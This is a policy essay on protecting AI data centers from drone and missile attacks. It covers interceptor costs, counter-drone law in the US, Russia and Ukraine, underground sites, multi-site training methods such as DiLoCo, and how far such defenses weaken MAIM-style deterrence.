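The defender spends roughly a hundred times as much as the attacker when using Patriot missiles, but less than a tenth as much when using interceptor drones. The spending ratio for real defenses falls somewhere in between, because they mix weapons and some shots miss.

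Defending a data center can be worthwhile even when it costs more than the attack. A building at New Carlisle is worth roughly $2 billion, so even $76 million would be a reasonable price for saving one. The defender is more likely to run out of missiles than money. Manufacturers made only hundreds of Patriot missiles in 2025, while Ukraine launched more than 5,000 long-range drones in the first half of August 2026. Armies also need Patriots to stop ballistic missiles, such as the one that destroyed Datagroup's data center in Kyiv, because interceptor drones are far too slow to catch them.

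Even air defenses with a 95 percent success rate let many weapons through when the attacker keeps firing. Through August, Iran or its allied militias claimed responsibility for more than 115 drone and missile strikes that damaged or destroyed structures at 26 military bases and other sites with American equipment, according to an Associated Press count in Newsweek. Many of those sites were presumably better protected than a data center.

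Interceptor drones also have limits. Mukhina (2026), in *From making interceptors to guarding sky*, reports that Russia is building as many as 500 jet-powered attack drones a month, which are harder to catch because they are faster than the propeller-driven Shahed. She also reports a claim by Wild Hornets, a Ukrainian company that makes interceptors, that its own unit has shot down more than 50 Shaheds.

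Lasers could cost very little per shot because they use electricity instead of ammunition, but bad weather weakens the beam. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has an anti-drone laser that has undergone a federal safety assessment. Speaking about the southern border and military bases, Secretary Pete Hegseth says such weapons can operate safely alongside civilian aircraft, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026).

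Larger sites are also harder to defend. Martin notes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that an average data center covers about 100,000 square feet, while the original plan for the Stargate UAE campus covered ten square miles. That is nearly 2,800 times the area. Short-range weapons that could cover an ordinary data center would leave most of such a campus unprotected, so its owner would need many more of them or a military willing to help.

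### Who may stop a drone in the United States

U.S. law generally bars data center owners from stopping a drone, though they are allowed to watch it. Jamming a drone can break communications law, taking over its controls can count as computer hacking, and shooting it down can violate laws against destroying aircraft. These laws long restricted the police too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026).

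In 2018 Congress gave the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security an exemption to let them protect certain facilities from drones. The defense and energy departments also had authority to respond to drones, but an ordinary commercial data center was unlikely to benefit from any of these powers.

The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 allowed the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security to act against drones whenever necessary to protect the public, including away from those facilities. It also allowed state, local and tribal police with federal training to disable drones, including to protect critical infrastructure. The new police powers expire at the end of 2031, according to the federal communications regulator (FCC, 2026).

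The July 2026 rule implemented the act under strict conditions. Officers can earn a certificate in drone detection through a free online course, but they need two weeks of training at an FBI center in Alabama to disable drones. By July 1 the center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, giving priority to cities hosting World Cup matches. None of the three largest AI campuses is in any of those cities.

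Crenshaw and Roberti call the single training center an unnecessary bottleneck. In October, twenty-nine governors from both parties asked for more training (Walsh 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). Private guards can't make up the shortage, because the rule bars contractors from certification.

Even trained officers must follow demanding procedures. Their agency has to notify the FBI at least 30 days before an operation to disable drones and submit a plan at least seven days before it starts. It also has to alert air traffic control within five minutes of switching on its equipment, or as soon as practical. Agencies and officers who knowingly skip such steps risk fines of up to $100,000 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026).

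Critical infrastructure sites can have a standing plan that lasts up to a year, so police could in principle guard an AI campus permanently. Their presence would matter in an attack like Spiderweb, because only people already at the site with the right certificate and equipment could react in time.

Radio interference is another source of dispute. CTIA, which represents American wireless companies, has asked the FCC to reconsider four decisions on counter-drone equipment. CTIA argues that one of the decisions departs from the FCC's earlier interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

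On November 9, five federal departments agreed on a joint process for testing and deploying counter-drone equipment. The agreement may reduce confusion among the agencies, but Newsweek reports that it does not respond to any particular new threat. American policy still mostly treats drones as a police matter, which makes sense for careless hobbyists and smugglers but much less for a foreign government trying to wreck a $39 billion campus.

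### Private air defense in Russia and Ukraine

Russia has gradually allowed more organizations to destroy drones. A law that took effect in August 2023 gave this power to the National Guard, the police, the security services and guards who work for government departments. Transport security staff gained similar powers in May 2025, and the Central Bank and Sberbank followed in June 2026, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper. By September the government was adding anti-drone guns to the equipment of post office managers and the staff who escort valuable mail.

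Other private companies have had to wait longer. In May, Russian media reported that the Defense Ministry had designed a way for them to buy heavy-caliber weapons, anti-aircraft artillery and jamming equipment. The head of the main business lobby had told Putin that companies were ready to pay but needed clear rules. In August, military engineer Vladimir Orlov said that private businesses still lacked the powers to defend themselves against drones (Lenta.ru, 2026).

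That same month, Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it adequately, including from drones. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, reports that the decree covers energy, telecommunications, transportation and utilities, among other sectors. Russian media said it was also affecting data centers, especially those that serve government agencies, banks and major service providers. Owners could now lose control of their property for failing to provide a defense that the law had mostly barred them from providing. The decree came about six weeks before the strikes on Yandex, which left little time for major construction.

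By mid-October the government had eased the limits on private sales, according to Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies. He told Vesti that companies had no specialists who knew how to run air defenses, and that data centers were still protecting themselves with metal grilles. He expected data centers to add jammers and anti-drone guns, which he said were not cheap. He thought only the state could deal with missiles.

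Sberbank's experience suggests that permission to destroy drones doesn't help much by itself. Ukraine hit its unfinished data center in Balakovo four months after Sberbank gained that right. However, the law was at least partly meant to help cash collectors, and an anti-drone gun that suits a cash van may be no use against a large drone attacking a building.

Russia is also increasing its supervision of guards. In November Vedomosti described a plan to let the National Guard fine private security firms over their reports on the sites they protect. The cabinet backed the fines in early December, according to Moskva 24 (2026).

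Ukraine has gone further in making private air defense part of the military system. Since November 2025, the government has allowed companies to form their own air defense groups under military command, and the first groups went into action in spring 2026. By mid-October, nearly 100 companies had joined and had destroyed more than 60 targets, according to Defense Ministry figures in Zakon i Biznes (2026), a Ukrainian legal newspaper. That is less than one target per company in about half a year, but many of the groups were probably new, and they can only shoot at targets that come within range.

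Ukraine's government loosened the rules again in November. Companies can now protect other companies' sites under contract and lend each other equipment, and the minimum age for members of the groups has dropped from 21 to 18. A data center owner could therefore hire air defense instead of building its own. *It should become something everyday, like ordinary security* (LB.ua, 2026, title translated) is an interview with Yaroslav Lapeiev, a veteran who described the work of the private air defense company Triarius. People in the business naturally hope private air defense will become that common, but the idea is sensible for a country that Russia attacks every night.

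### Nets, barriers and camouflage

Owners can start by adding protection to an existing site. Nets and metal frames can catch a drone or set it off away from the building. Barriers can shield outdoor cooling machinery and generators. Camouflage makes the site harder to recognize from the air, but it does little for a building whose location is widely known.

None of these measures gives complete protection. According to Antoniuk, the Russian oil company Rosneft acknowledged in a leaked document that many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. But debris is less dangerous to a data center than to a refinery, and a net that stops a drone short of the wall could limit the damage to a broken window instead of a fire among the servers.

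In late October, after the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank, Russia's Ministry of Digital Development approved recommendations for protecting data centers. They apply to planned, unfinished and working sites, whoever owns them, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). The ministry recommends physical reinforcement and electronic warfare equipment, and it wants a coordination center to link data center operators with the emergency services and the military.

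A site's level of protection depends on which of three categories it belongs to. K1, the highest, covers sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. K2 covers sites that support important regional or industrial systems, and K3 covers corporate data centers whose failure would mainly hurt the company. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports these details, citing the newspaper Kommersant.

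These categories would not suit a country that feared MAIM. They rank data centers by how much trouble an outage would cause, which might be very little at a campus that only trained AI models. Russia's most advanced AI project could therefore end up in the lowest category. A government at war can reasonably put tax records and payments first, especially as Ukraine struck Federal Tax Service data centers in late October.

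Most of what Russia has announced does not exist yet.

| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Protection around outdoor equipment | Some data centers have begun | Antoniuk |
| Anti-drone nets at data centers | Operators are installing them | The Insider |
| Frames for nets at Moscow power sites | Installation began in August | Antoniuk |
| Lower visibility and layered defenses at existing sites | Ministry recommendation | The Insider |
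| Underground or bunker construction for new strategic sites | Ministry recommendation | The Insider |
| Rostelecom's underground data centers | Plan, with a possible partner in talks | Meduza |

The Insider reports that the measures could raise prices for data center services by up to 10 percent. That seems low for bunkers, so the estimate may mostly reflect nets, barriers and equipment. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the Russian hosting company RUVDS, expects a significant increase in capital spending that customers will eventually pay for. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov has acknowledged that protection is expensive, according to a Vesti headline from October 14, and said the authorities were talking to companies about it.

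Some customers were asking for protection well before the strikes on Yandex. In July the large Russian insurer VSK invited proposals for housing 50 racks in or near Moscow, with resistance to drone attack as the key requirement. It asked for structures to catch drones, winding ventilation ducts, and a building that could withstand an explosion equivalent to 80 kilograms of TNT, CNews reported. That is near the top of the range for a Shahed's warhead, so VSK apparently had a specific threat in mind. It also required Tier III, a common reliability standard meant mainly to keep a data center running during equipment failures and maintenance.

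VSK was only collecting information from suppliers, so its request shows demand but not that anyone can meet it. Fifty racks is also a tiny order. In the Gulf, customers may want Amazon to assure them that the March disruptions won't happen again. Martin doubts that Amazon or its competitors in the region could reasonably give that assurance, since none of them controls whether Iran attacks.

### Underground data centers

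On November 2, Russian media reported that Rostelecom, the country's largest internet provider, planned to build data centers underground. It was discussing a joint project with the mining company Nornickel, which could contribute its experience of underground construction, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). Sources said such sites could withstand drones and some missiles. Ars Technica reported only that Rostelecom had raised the possibility in the talks, according to Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026).

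Some data centers are already underground. The Lefdal data center in Norway, for example, occupies a former mine and uses cold water from a fjord for cooling. But building an underground data center big enough for advanced AI is difficult.

Heat is the main obstacle to moving a large data center underground. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so New Carlisle's servers would give off about 1,037 megawatts at full power. If engineers moved them into a mine and cooled them with water that warmed by 10 degrees Celsius, each cubic meter of water would absorb about 42 megajoules. They would need to pump about 25 cubic meters per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. A 10-megawatt data center would need only about a quarter of a cubic meter per second, so an underground site for government records is far more realistic than an underground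 New Carlisle.

Unless an underground data center is next to a fjord or a large river, its cooling water has to return to equipment on the surface to release heat. Power also has to come from outside, and backup generators need air and an exhaust outlet. An attack could therefore still shut the site down, but it would be much less likely to destroy the chips, which would be a real improvement for a Russian company.

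The cost of strengthening a data center may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The building is only part of the price of an AI campus, so a large percentage increase in its cost would raise the total by a smaller percentage. A stronger building might also be cheaper to insure.

Construction time is a harder problem to solve. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that putting even Abilene's first building underground would take at least four years. If the largest AI data center kept doubling in size every ten months, the largest ordinary site would be nearly 30 times as big by the time the underground one opened. Growth may well slow before then, and an owner could wait until the end of construction to install the newest chips. Even so, an AI company in a race would have to accept a long delay to protect against an attack that might never happen.

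A source at Rostelecom told Vedomosti that putting data centers underground was the last of three levels of protection, after keeping backup copies of data at another site and spreading computing over several locations.

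## Spreading computing across sites and choosing safer places

Copying data and spreading computing across sites limit how much the owner loses when a drone gets through, but they don't stop any drones. Protecting data this way costs the least, keeping a service running costs considerably more, and a training run is the hardest to save.

### Data and services

Backing up data requires only storage. An AI model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one ordinary hard drive. The copy has to be far enough away to survive an attack on the original. It also has to be recent, because the owner loses anything added since the last copy.

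Keeping a service running through an attack also takes spare servers. To survive the loss of one site, a company with two equal sites has to leave half its servers idle, while a company with ten has to leave only a tenth idle. Spreading servers across more sites therefore makes it cheaper to survive an attack of a given size, but the attacker may hit more sites than the company planned for, as Ukraine did with Yandex.

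Idle capacity is particularly expensive when it consists of AI chips. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30 percent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The paper also reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A developer that lost a campus might be able to make a similar deal with a competitor, but if an attack hit several developers at once, they would all be bidding for the same chips.

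To continue, a training run needs both a copy of the unfinished model and a huge number of free chips.

### Ukrainian data abroad and Russian data at home

Keeping critical data in allied European countries has helped Ukraine limit the damage from Russian strikes, ABC News reports. Russia, by contrast, requires data to stay in the country, and Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group says that having everything there makes it "relatively easier to take down".

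Russia would have trouble copying Ukraine's approach, since most of its European neighbors support Ukraine and could seize the servers. Data stored abroad is also easier for foreign courts and intelligence agencies to reach, which is the usual reason for keeping it at home. An encrypted copy abroad, with the key in Russia, would reduce that risk. Such copies might have saved some of the data that Yandex's customers lost, but so might backups elsewhere in Russia.

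The comparison says less about services, because foreign copies of Ukraine's records didn't keep households in Kyiv online when Russia hit their internet providers.

### How several sites train one model

Developers normally train a large model in one data center because the chips have to exchange results after every step, as Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, explains. In its simplest form, a step works like this:

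1. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different batch of training examples.
2. Each group calculates a gradient, which shows how much to raise or lower every parameter to reduce the model's errors.
3. The groups exchange their gradients, average them and make the same change to every copy.
4. The next step starts once the slowest group has finished.

A gradient contains one number for every parameter. At two bytes per number, the gradient for a model with 12 billion parameters takes up 24 gigabytes, or 192 gigabits. Sending it over a link that carries 5 gigabits per second would take 38 seconds. If the calculations took only a few seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

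Distance also causes delay, however much data the link can carry. A signal takes about 11 milliseconds to travel 1,100 kilometers through optical fiber and back. One such delay per training step would hardly matter, but a very large model has to be split across chips that exchange data many times within each step. Developers therefore keep the chips that share a copy of the model close together, even when they train at several sites.

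DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets sites that are training a shared model communicate less often. Each site trains by itself for *H* steps and then sends only the overall change in its parameters. The system averages these changes across the sites, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the new version back. This cuts total traffic by a factor of *H* compared with communicating after every step.

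The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges because each site trains on different examples. Averaging their changes is therefore less accurate than it would be if the sites were in constant contact. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss of quality as the downside of reducing traffic between sites.

Later versions also divide the model into fragments and send one at a time while training continues. With 24 fragments and one exchange per step, each exchange for the 12-billion-parameter model would carry 8 gigabits, which takes less than two seconds at 5 gigabits per second. In Reddy's simulation of a 1,000-kilometer link, rounding each number from 16 bits to 5 tripled the rate at which the fiber could carry updates.

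The most important change for surviving an attack came in April 2026, when *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev et al., 2026) described a system whose sites no longer wait for one another. A central program combines updates from whichever sites are available, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. If one site drops out, the others carry on, and it can catch up when it returns.

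Douillard and colleagues tested this by simulating hardware failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model. They assumed 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that one failed every 26 seconds. With the chips in eight independent groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work. The conventional method spent 58 percent, even though it could drop failed chips and continue with the rest. The models produced by the two methods averaged 69.8 and 69.7 on text tests.

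The simulation covered chips that fail and later recover, a much milder problem than a fire that destroys a building, but the same design should help with both. If a developer permanently lost one of eight equal sites, it would lose an eighth of its computing capacity and could continue training with the rest. Every site also holds a full copy of the model, so the developer would still have a recent copy elsewhere.

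### Multi-site training in 2025 and 2026

Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), the company's announcement of the method. The training used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can often provide, and was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for the conventional one.

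The announcement also compares the new method's 88 percent useful time with 27 percent for conventional training. The 27 percent matches the paper's result for a system that cannot work around failed chips, so the 58 percent above is a fairer comparison.

Microsoft has built the largest publicly announced link between distant AI sites. In November 2025 it said it had connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, GeekWire reported. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* quotes a company manager describing "a network of sites" supporting a single training job. But Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site had no working AI capacity as late as January 2026. If so, Microsoft built the connection months before it could train a large model across both sites. By April, Wisconsin had the equivalent of about 450,000 Nvidia H100s, an AI chip that analysts use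 as a unit of computing capacity.

| Project | Sites | What the company has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo | Four US regions | A trained model with 12 billion parameters |
| Microsoft's Fairwater | Wisconsin and Atlanta, 1,100 km apart | A working link, intended for single training jobs |
| WhiteFibre Continuum | Two data centers 83 km apart | A commercial service that combines their GPUs |

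The third project is described in Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*.

Twelve billion parameters is small for a 2026 model, and the largest model Douillard and colleagues tested had 9 billion. They found that their method improved relative to conventional training as models grew, which is encouraging but doesn't prove it would work for the most advanced models. AI companies also publish little about how they train their best models, so they may be using methods more advanced than the published ones.

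Multi-site training depends on the links between sites, but it can tolerate some interruptions. In Reddy's simulation, missing 2 percent of the exchanges between sites made no clear difference, but missing about a quarter of them in long outages raised the model's error by 16 percent. That model had only 22,000 parameters. A language model with 70 million parameters was less sensitive, at least early in training, when missing a fifth of the exchanges raised its error by about 2 percent.

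### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an unfinished model. It contains the parameters, the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them, and a record of which examples the model has already been trained on. A developer with an intact checkpoint loses only the work done since it was saved.

At roughly 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would take up 14 terabytes. Sending it to another region at 5 gigabits per second would take a little over six hours. A developer that sent a checkpoint every day would lose about a day of training if its campus burned down, or slightly more if the latest copy was still being transferred.

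Developers already need to save their training progress often because hardware fails frequently. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta had one interruption for every 47,000 GPU-hours while training its Muse Wonder models. At that rate, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes. Meta still spent more than 85 percent of the first stage of training on useful work, so each interruption could hardly have erased hours of progress.

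Checkpoints are quickest to save on the same campus as the chips, where a fire could destroy both. Checkpoints made for ordinary failures therefore protect against an attack only if the developer also sends copies to another site.

### Why companies still build enormous campuses

Meta trained Muse Wonder at one campus, Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. The campus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings that work as a single machine, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs. On one of its hardware platforms there, every GPU has 800 gigabits per second of network capacity, 160 times as much as the fastest links between Google's four regions. With connections this fast, Meta doesn't need methods that give up some accuracy to reduce network traffic.

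The difficulty of securing power and land can push companies either to concentrate computing or to spread it out. A company that has secured a gigawatt of electricity and permission to build has good reason to put as many chips there as it can, rather than start again in another town. But few places can supply that much power. Lagonsin cites limits on power, land and permits as the reason for linking WhiteFibre's two sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect clusters in different regions for similar reasons.

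The extra cost of splitting a campus may be modest, because computing equipment is the largest expense and a developer needs the same number of chips either way. The developer would still have to pay for more grid connections, long-distance fiber and staff, and would give up some speed or simplicity. Companies under pressure to release the next model first may care more about the lost speed than the extra cost.

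Some developers have most of their computing capacity in one place, while others have spread it widely. The totals below are Epoch AI's tentative estimates for the end of 2025.

| Developer | Total capacity, in H100 equivalents | Largest location | Share at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Two sites in Memphis, about 550,000 | 79 to 92 percent |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | New Carlisle, about 500,000 | Up to half |
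| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Fairwater Atlanta, about 370,000, which Microsoft also uses | 22 percent at most |

Anthropic has since added capacity elsewhere, including Colossus 1, but New Carlisle has also grown, to about 690,000 H100 equivalents by March 2026. Google is more spread out. By the end of May, Epoch AI's data showed working AI capacity at 13 Google sites, totaling about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about a fifth of that. But three of the 13 are in or around Omaha, and sites that close together offer less protection than sites farther apart, as Amazon found when drones hit two of its zones in the UAE.

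Individual campuses are growing quickly. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled only every ten months, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI expects the Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 4.5 million H100 equivalents by mid-2028, at a cost of $85.7 billion. That would be more than two and a half times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

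Even so, the largest campus may not hold a growing share of a developer's capacity. Doubling every seven months means growing about 3.3-fold a year, while OpenAI's total capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If both trends continued, later attacks on the largest campus would destroy more valuable equipment than earlier ones but leave the developer with a slightly larger share of its capacity.

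A country also has many chips outside its leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. In an emergency, a government could order other companies to lend their chips to an important training run. Those chips are scattered and varied, but they would be more useful than they once were because Decoupled DiLoCo can combine different generations of hardware.

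### The revised Emirati campus

The clearest example of air attacks changing a large AI project is in the United Arab Emirates. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country. The report, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), relies on six unnamed people, four of whom described the new layout.

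The first phase, a one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection from air attack. Its first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026. Two of the sources said the cluster was near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran attacked during the war. Iran had published a video in April with a map of the cluster's supposed location.

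Officials are also considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military records. Their plans include interceptors, jammers, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling systems. Reuters could not determine how close the plan was to completion, or how much cost and delay it would add. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned but that the details were under continuous review.

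Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy in one attack, but the whole country is within range of Iran's Shahed drones. If the UAE divided the remaining four gigawatts among four locations, each would still be very large, about as big as New Carlisle. The government would have to defend five places instead of one, and short-range weapons at one site couldn't protect the others.

Storing copies of Emirati data in another country would avoid that problem, as it does for Ukraine. But moving the computing itself abroad would defeat much of the project's purpose, which is to make the UAE an AI power as it relies less on oil.

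### Insurance and the choice of country

War insurance in the Gulf became much more expensive after the fighting began. Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations cites an April 1 Semafor report whose headline put the increase at 1,900 percent, which would make insurance 20 times as expensive as before. The figure dates from the second month of the war and isn't specific to data centers, so it's only a rough guide to what their owners pay.

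Such an increase might still be affordable. Suppose war insurance for the $30 billion Stargate cluster cost 0.05 percent of its value each year before the increase, or $15 million. Twenty times that would be $300 million, which is only 1 percent of the cluster's value. An insurer's refusal to cover the whole site could be a bigger obstacle, because lenders may not want to finance $30 billion of equipment without insurance.

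Insurance pays only for the equipment and can't restore a customer's lost data or a developer's lost time. Martin expects the Gulf to remain risky for data centers long after the war ends, and companies may decide to keep their most important work out of the region even if they can insure a building there.

The largest planned campuses are mostly in the United States. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that sites in Iowa and Louisiana would each reach at least about 3.5 million H100 equivalents by the start of 2028, compared with 2 million for Stargate UAE. The American projects began before the strikes on Amazon's data centers, so fear of drones doesn't explain them.

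## How protection changes the credibility of the threat

Protecting a data center against drones helps its owner no matter who attacks. Under MAIM, however, anything that makes an AI campus harder to sabotage also weakens the threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on to restrain its owner.

A threat to attack a data center is credible if the attack would delay the AI project enough to matter and the attacker would accept the consequences. Ability and willingness don't always go together. Ukraine was willing to attack Yandex, but outsiders can confirm only a few weeks' delay to Russian AI. China might find a way to wreck a data center building in Indiana and still consider the attack too dangerous. Willingness depends partly on ability, though, since a government might take risks to delay a dangerous rival by three years that it wouldn't take for three weeks.

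### How long a strike would delay a project

How much delay an attacker needs depends on what it plans to do with the time. A six-month delay, Delaney's benchmark, would give a country that was six months behind about enough time to catch up, but a country that only wanted to start negotiations could manage with less.

The delay an attack causes depends on how much computing capacity it removes and for how long. As a simplified example, suppose a developer trains a model at several identical sites, any of which can do any of the work, and an attack removes a share *f* of the developer's computing capacity for *T* months. During that time the project runs at 1 − *f* of its normal speed, so it falls *f* × *T* months behind schedule. It can't make up the lost time later, because it can't run faster than full speed.

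If an outage lasted 12 months, a developer that lost its only site would finish 12 months late. A developer with six sites would finish 6 months late if it lost three of them and 2 months late if it lost one.

The delay can be shorter if the project is nearly finished. If *W* months of full-speed work remain and *W* is less than (1 − *f*) × *T*, the surviving sites can finish the job before the damaged ones reopen. They need *W* / (1 − *f*) months instead of *W*, so the delay is *W* × *f* / (1 − *f*). For example, if three months of work remain and half the capacity is gone, the project takes six months and finishes three months late.

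| Sites lost for 12 months | Delay to a long project | Delay with 3 months of work left |
|---|---|---|
| The only site | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three of six | 6 months | 3 months |
| One of six | 2 months | About 18 days |

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of a real attack's effects. Real sites differ in size and equipment, and a developer might also lose its latest checkpoint.

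The formula still helps in comparing developers. Based on Epoch AI's tentative figures for the end of 2025, shutting each developer's largest location for a year would have delayed xAI by nine to eleven months, Anthropic by up to six and OpenAI by less than three. An attacker would have had to keep OpenAI's largest location shut for more than two years to delay the company by six months.

### Strikes on a whole country's AI hardware

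Wrecking one company's campus might put another company from the same country in the lead. A government that wanted to hold back a whole country would have to attack many more sites.

One quantitative analysis, written with Delaney as a mentor, estimates how much such a campaign would delay superintelligence. It starts with forecasts of US and Chinese computing capacity and of how quickly researchers will make AI software more efficient. It then removes part of a country's hardware and calculates how much later that country would reach superintelligence.

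In this analysis, a single round of strikes on data centers achieves little, even if it destroys 90 percent of a country's capacity, because so much new hardware arrives every year. Suppose a developer growing about fourfold a year, as OpenAI recently has, lost 90 percent of its chips but received all its new ones on time. It would be back to its original capacity in less than six months. After a year it would have 3.1 times that capacity instead of 4 times, putting it about two months behind schedule.

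Destroying chip factories can cause a delay almost ten times as long as destroying data centers, because it cuts off the supply of replacement chips. But it works best early, when there is little evidence that anybody is close to superintelligence. By the time that evidence appears, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. Strikes cause the longest delay when the attacker hits both data centers and factories and then keeps destroying 90 percent of new capacity every month, which amounts to a permanent war. Even then, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by no more than three years.

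The defender can also concentrate its surviving chips. In one version of the calculation, the government gives nine-tenths of the country's remaining chips to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and factories. After a weaker attack on the factories alone, the leading company can end up with more computing capacity than it would have had in peacetime.

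The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing capacity with a lead of one to two years, which provides a rough check on these results. That seems reasonable, since a developer whose computing capacity grows fourfold a year takes about 20 months to grow tenfold. A country that lost 90 percent of its chips would therefore fall behind by roughly one to two years, or less if it could replace them.

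Some of the analysis's assumptions probably make the defender look too resilient. One is that a country keeps paying for new data centers while the old ones are being bombed. Russia repaired its refineries under fire, but Amazon had not fully restored its Gulf regions after more than six months. Private investors might refuse to finance replacements, as the analysis acknowledges, and then the government would have to pay.

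Giving one company nine-tenths of a country's chips would also be difficult, because the chips would be of different kinds and spread across many buildings. Google's published experiment with training across distant regions used a model with only 12 billion parameters.

The analysis also assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research, so that developers can make up for lost chips with better algorithms. If progress depends more on hardware than the analysis assumes, strikes would cause longer delays. But a sudden leap to superintelligence would also be less likely, so rivals would have less reason to attack.

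However, the analysis assumes that the attack destroys a given amount of hardware, without estimating the chance that it would. By its count, an attacker would need to hit at least several dozen targets, and it describes a Chinese attack on that scale as almost infeasible. Ukraine hit five data centers in 11 days, in a neighboring country with thin air defenses.

The main finding, that strikes can delay a determined country but can't stop it permanently, remains fairly sound despite these doubts. The exact delay estimates are less reliable because they depend on forecasts about a technology that nobody has built.

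### Whether a government would go through with it

States have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would do so over AI. Without direct experience of superintelligence, leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's program. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless.

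Rendall and colleagues add that a government might still take the risk, as the United States did in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was a rival with a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that Hendrycks and his co-authors call a recursion.

The Cuban missile crisis also supports caution. President Kennedy had photographs of the missile sites, which is better evidence than a government is likely to have about an AI project, and he still chose a naval blockade over the airstrikes some of his advisers wanted.

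In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, said that US agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AI project, including military strikes on data centers. He also said that bombing would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. *Look who wants to start another war!*, a blog post by ludditus, quotes the South China Morning Post's report of his remarks. Militaries plan for many wars that they never fight, so Stokes's proposal is weak evidence that a president would order an attack.

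A threat can also fail because the other side doesn't believe it. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

A country can make attacks on its data centers less attractive by committing in advance to specific responses, even if it doesn't protect the buildings. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States do this for its AI infrastructure, and describes the lack of a clear position as a significant gap in American strategy. It proposes a detailed, mostly secret framework to guide officials and a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement to warn adversaries. The responses it mentions, economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, might discourage minor sabotage, but a government that believed its survival was at stake would worry much more about military retaliation.

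A state deciding whether to attack also has to consider what will happen if it does nothing, which depends partly on what it expects its rival to do with superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the possibility that the United States would use a decisive AI advantage to undermine another country's survival. The paper's options for showing US restraint include diplomacy, rules on war powers, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

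If a rival believed such promises, it would have less reason to attack. Delaney thinks the promises could help a little, but he doubts that anything the United States did beforehand could bind it once it had a decisive advantage, because other countries could no longer pressure it.

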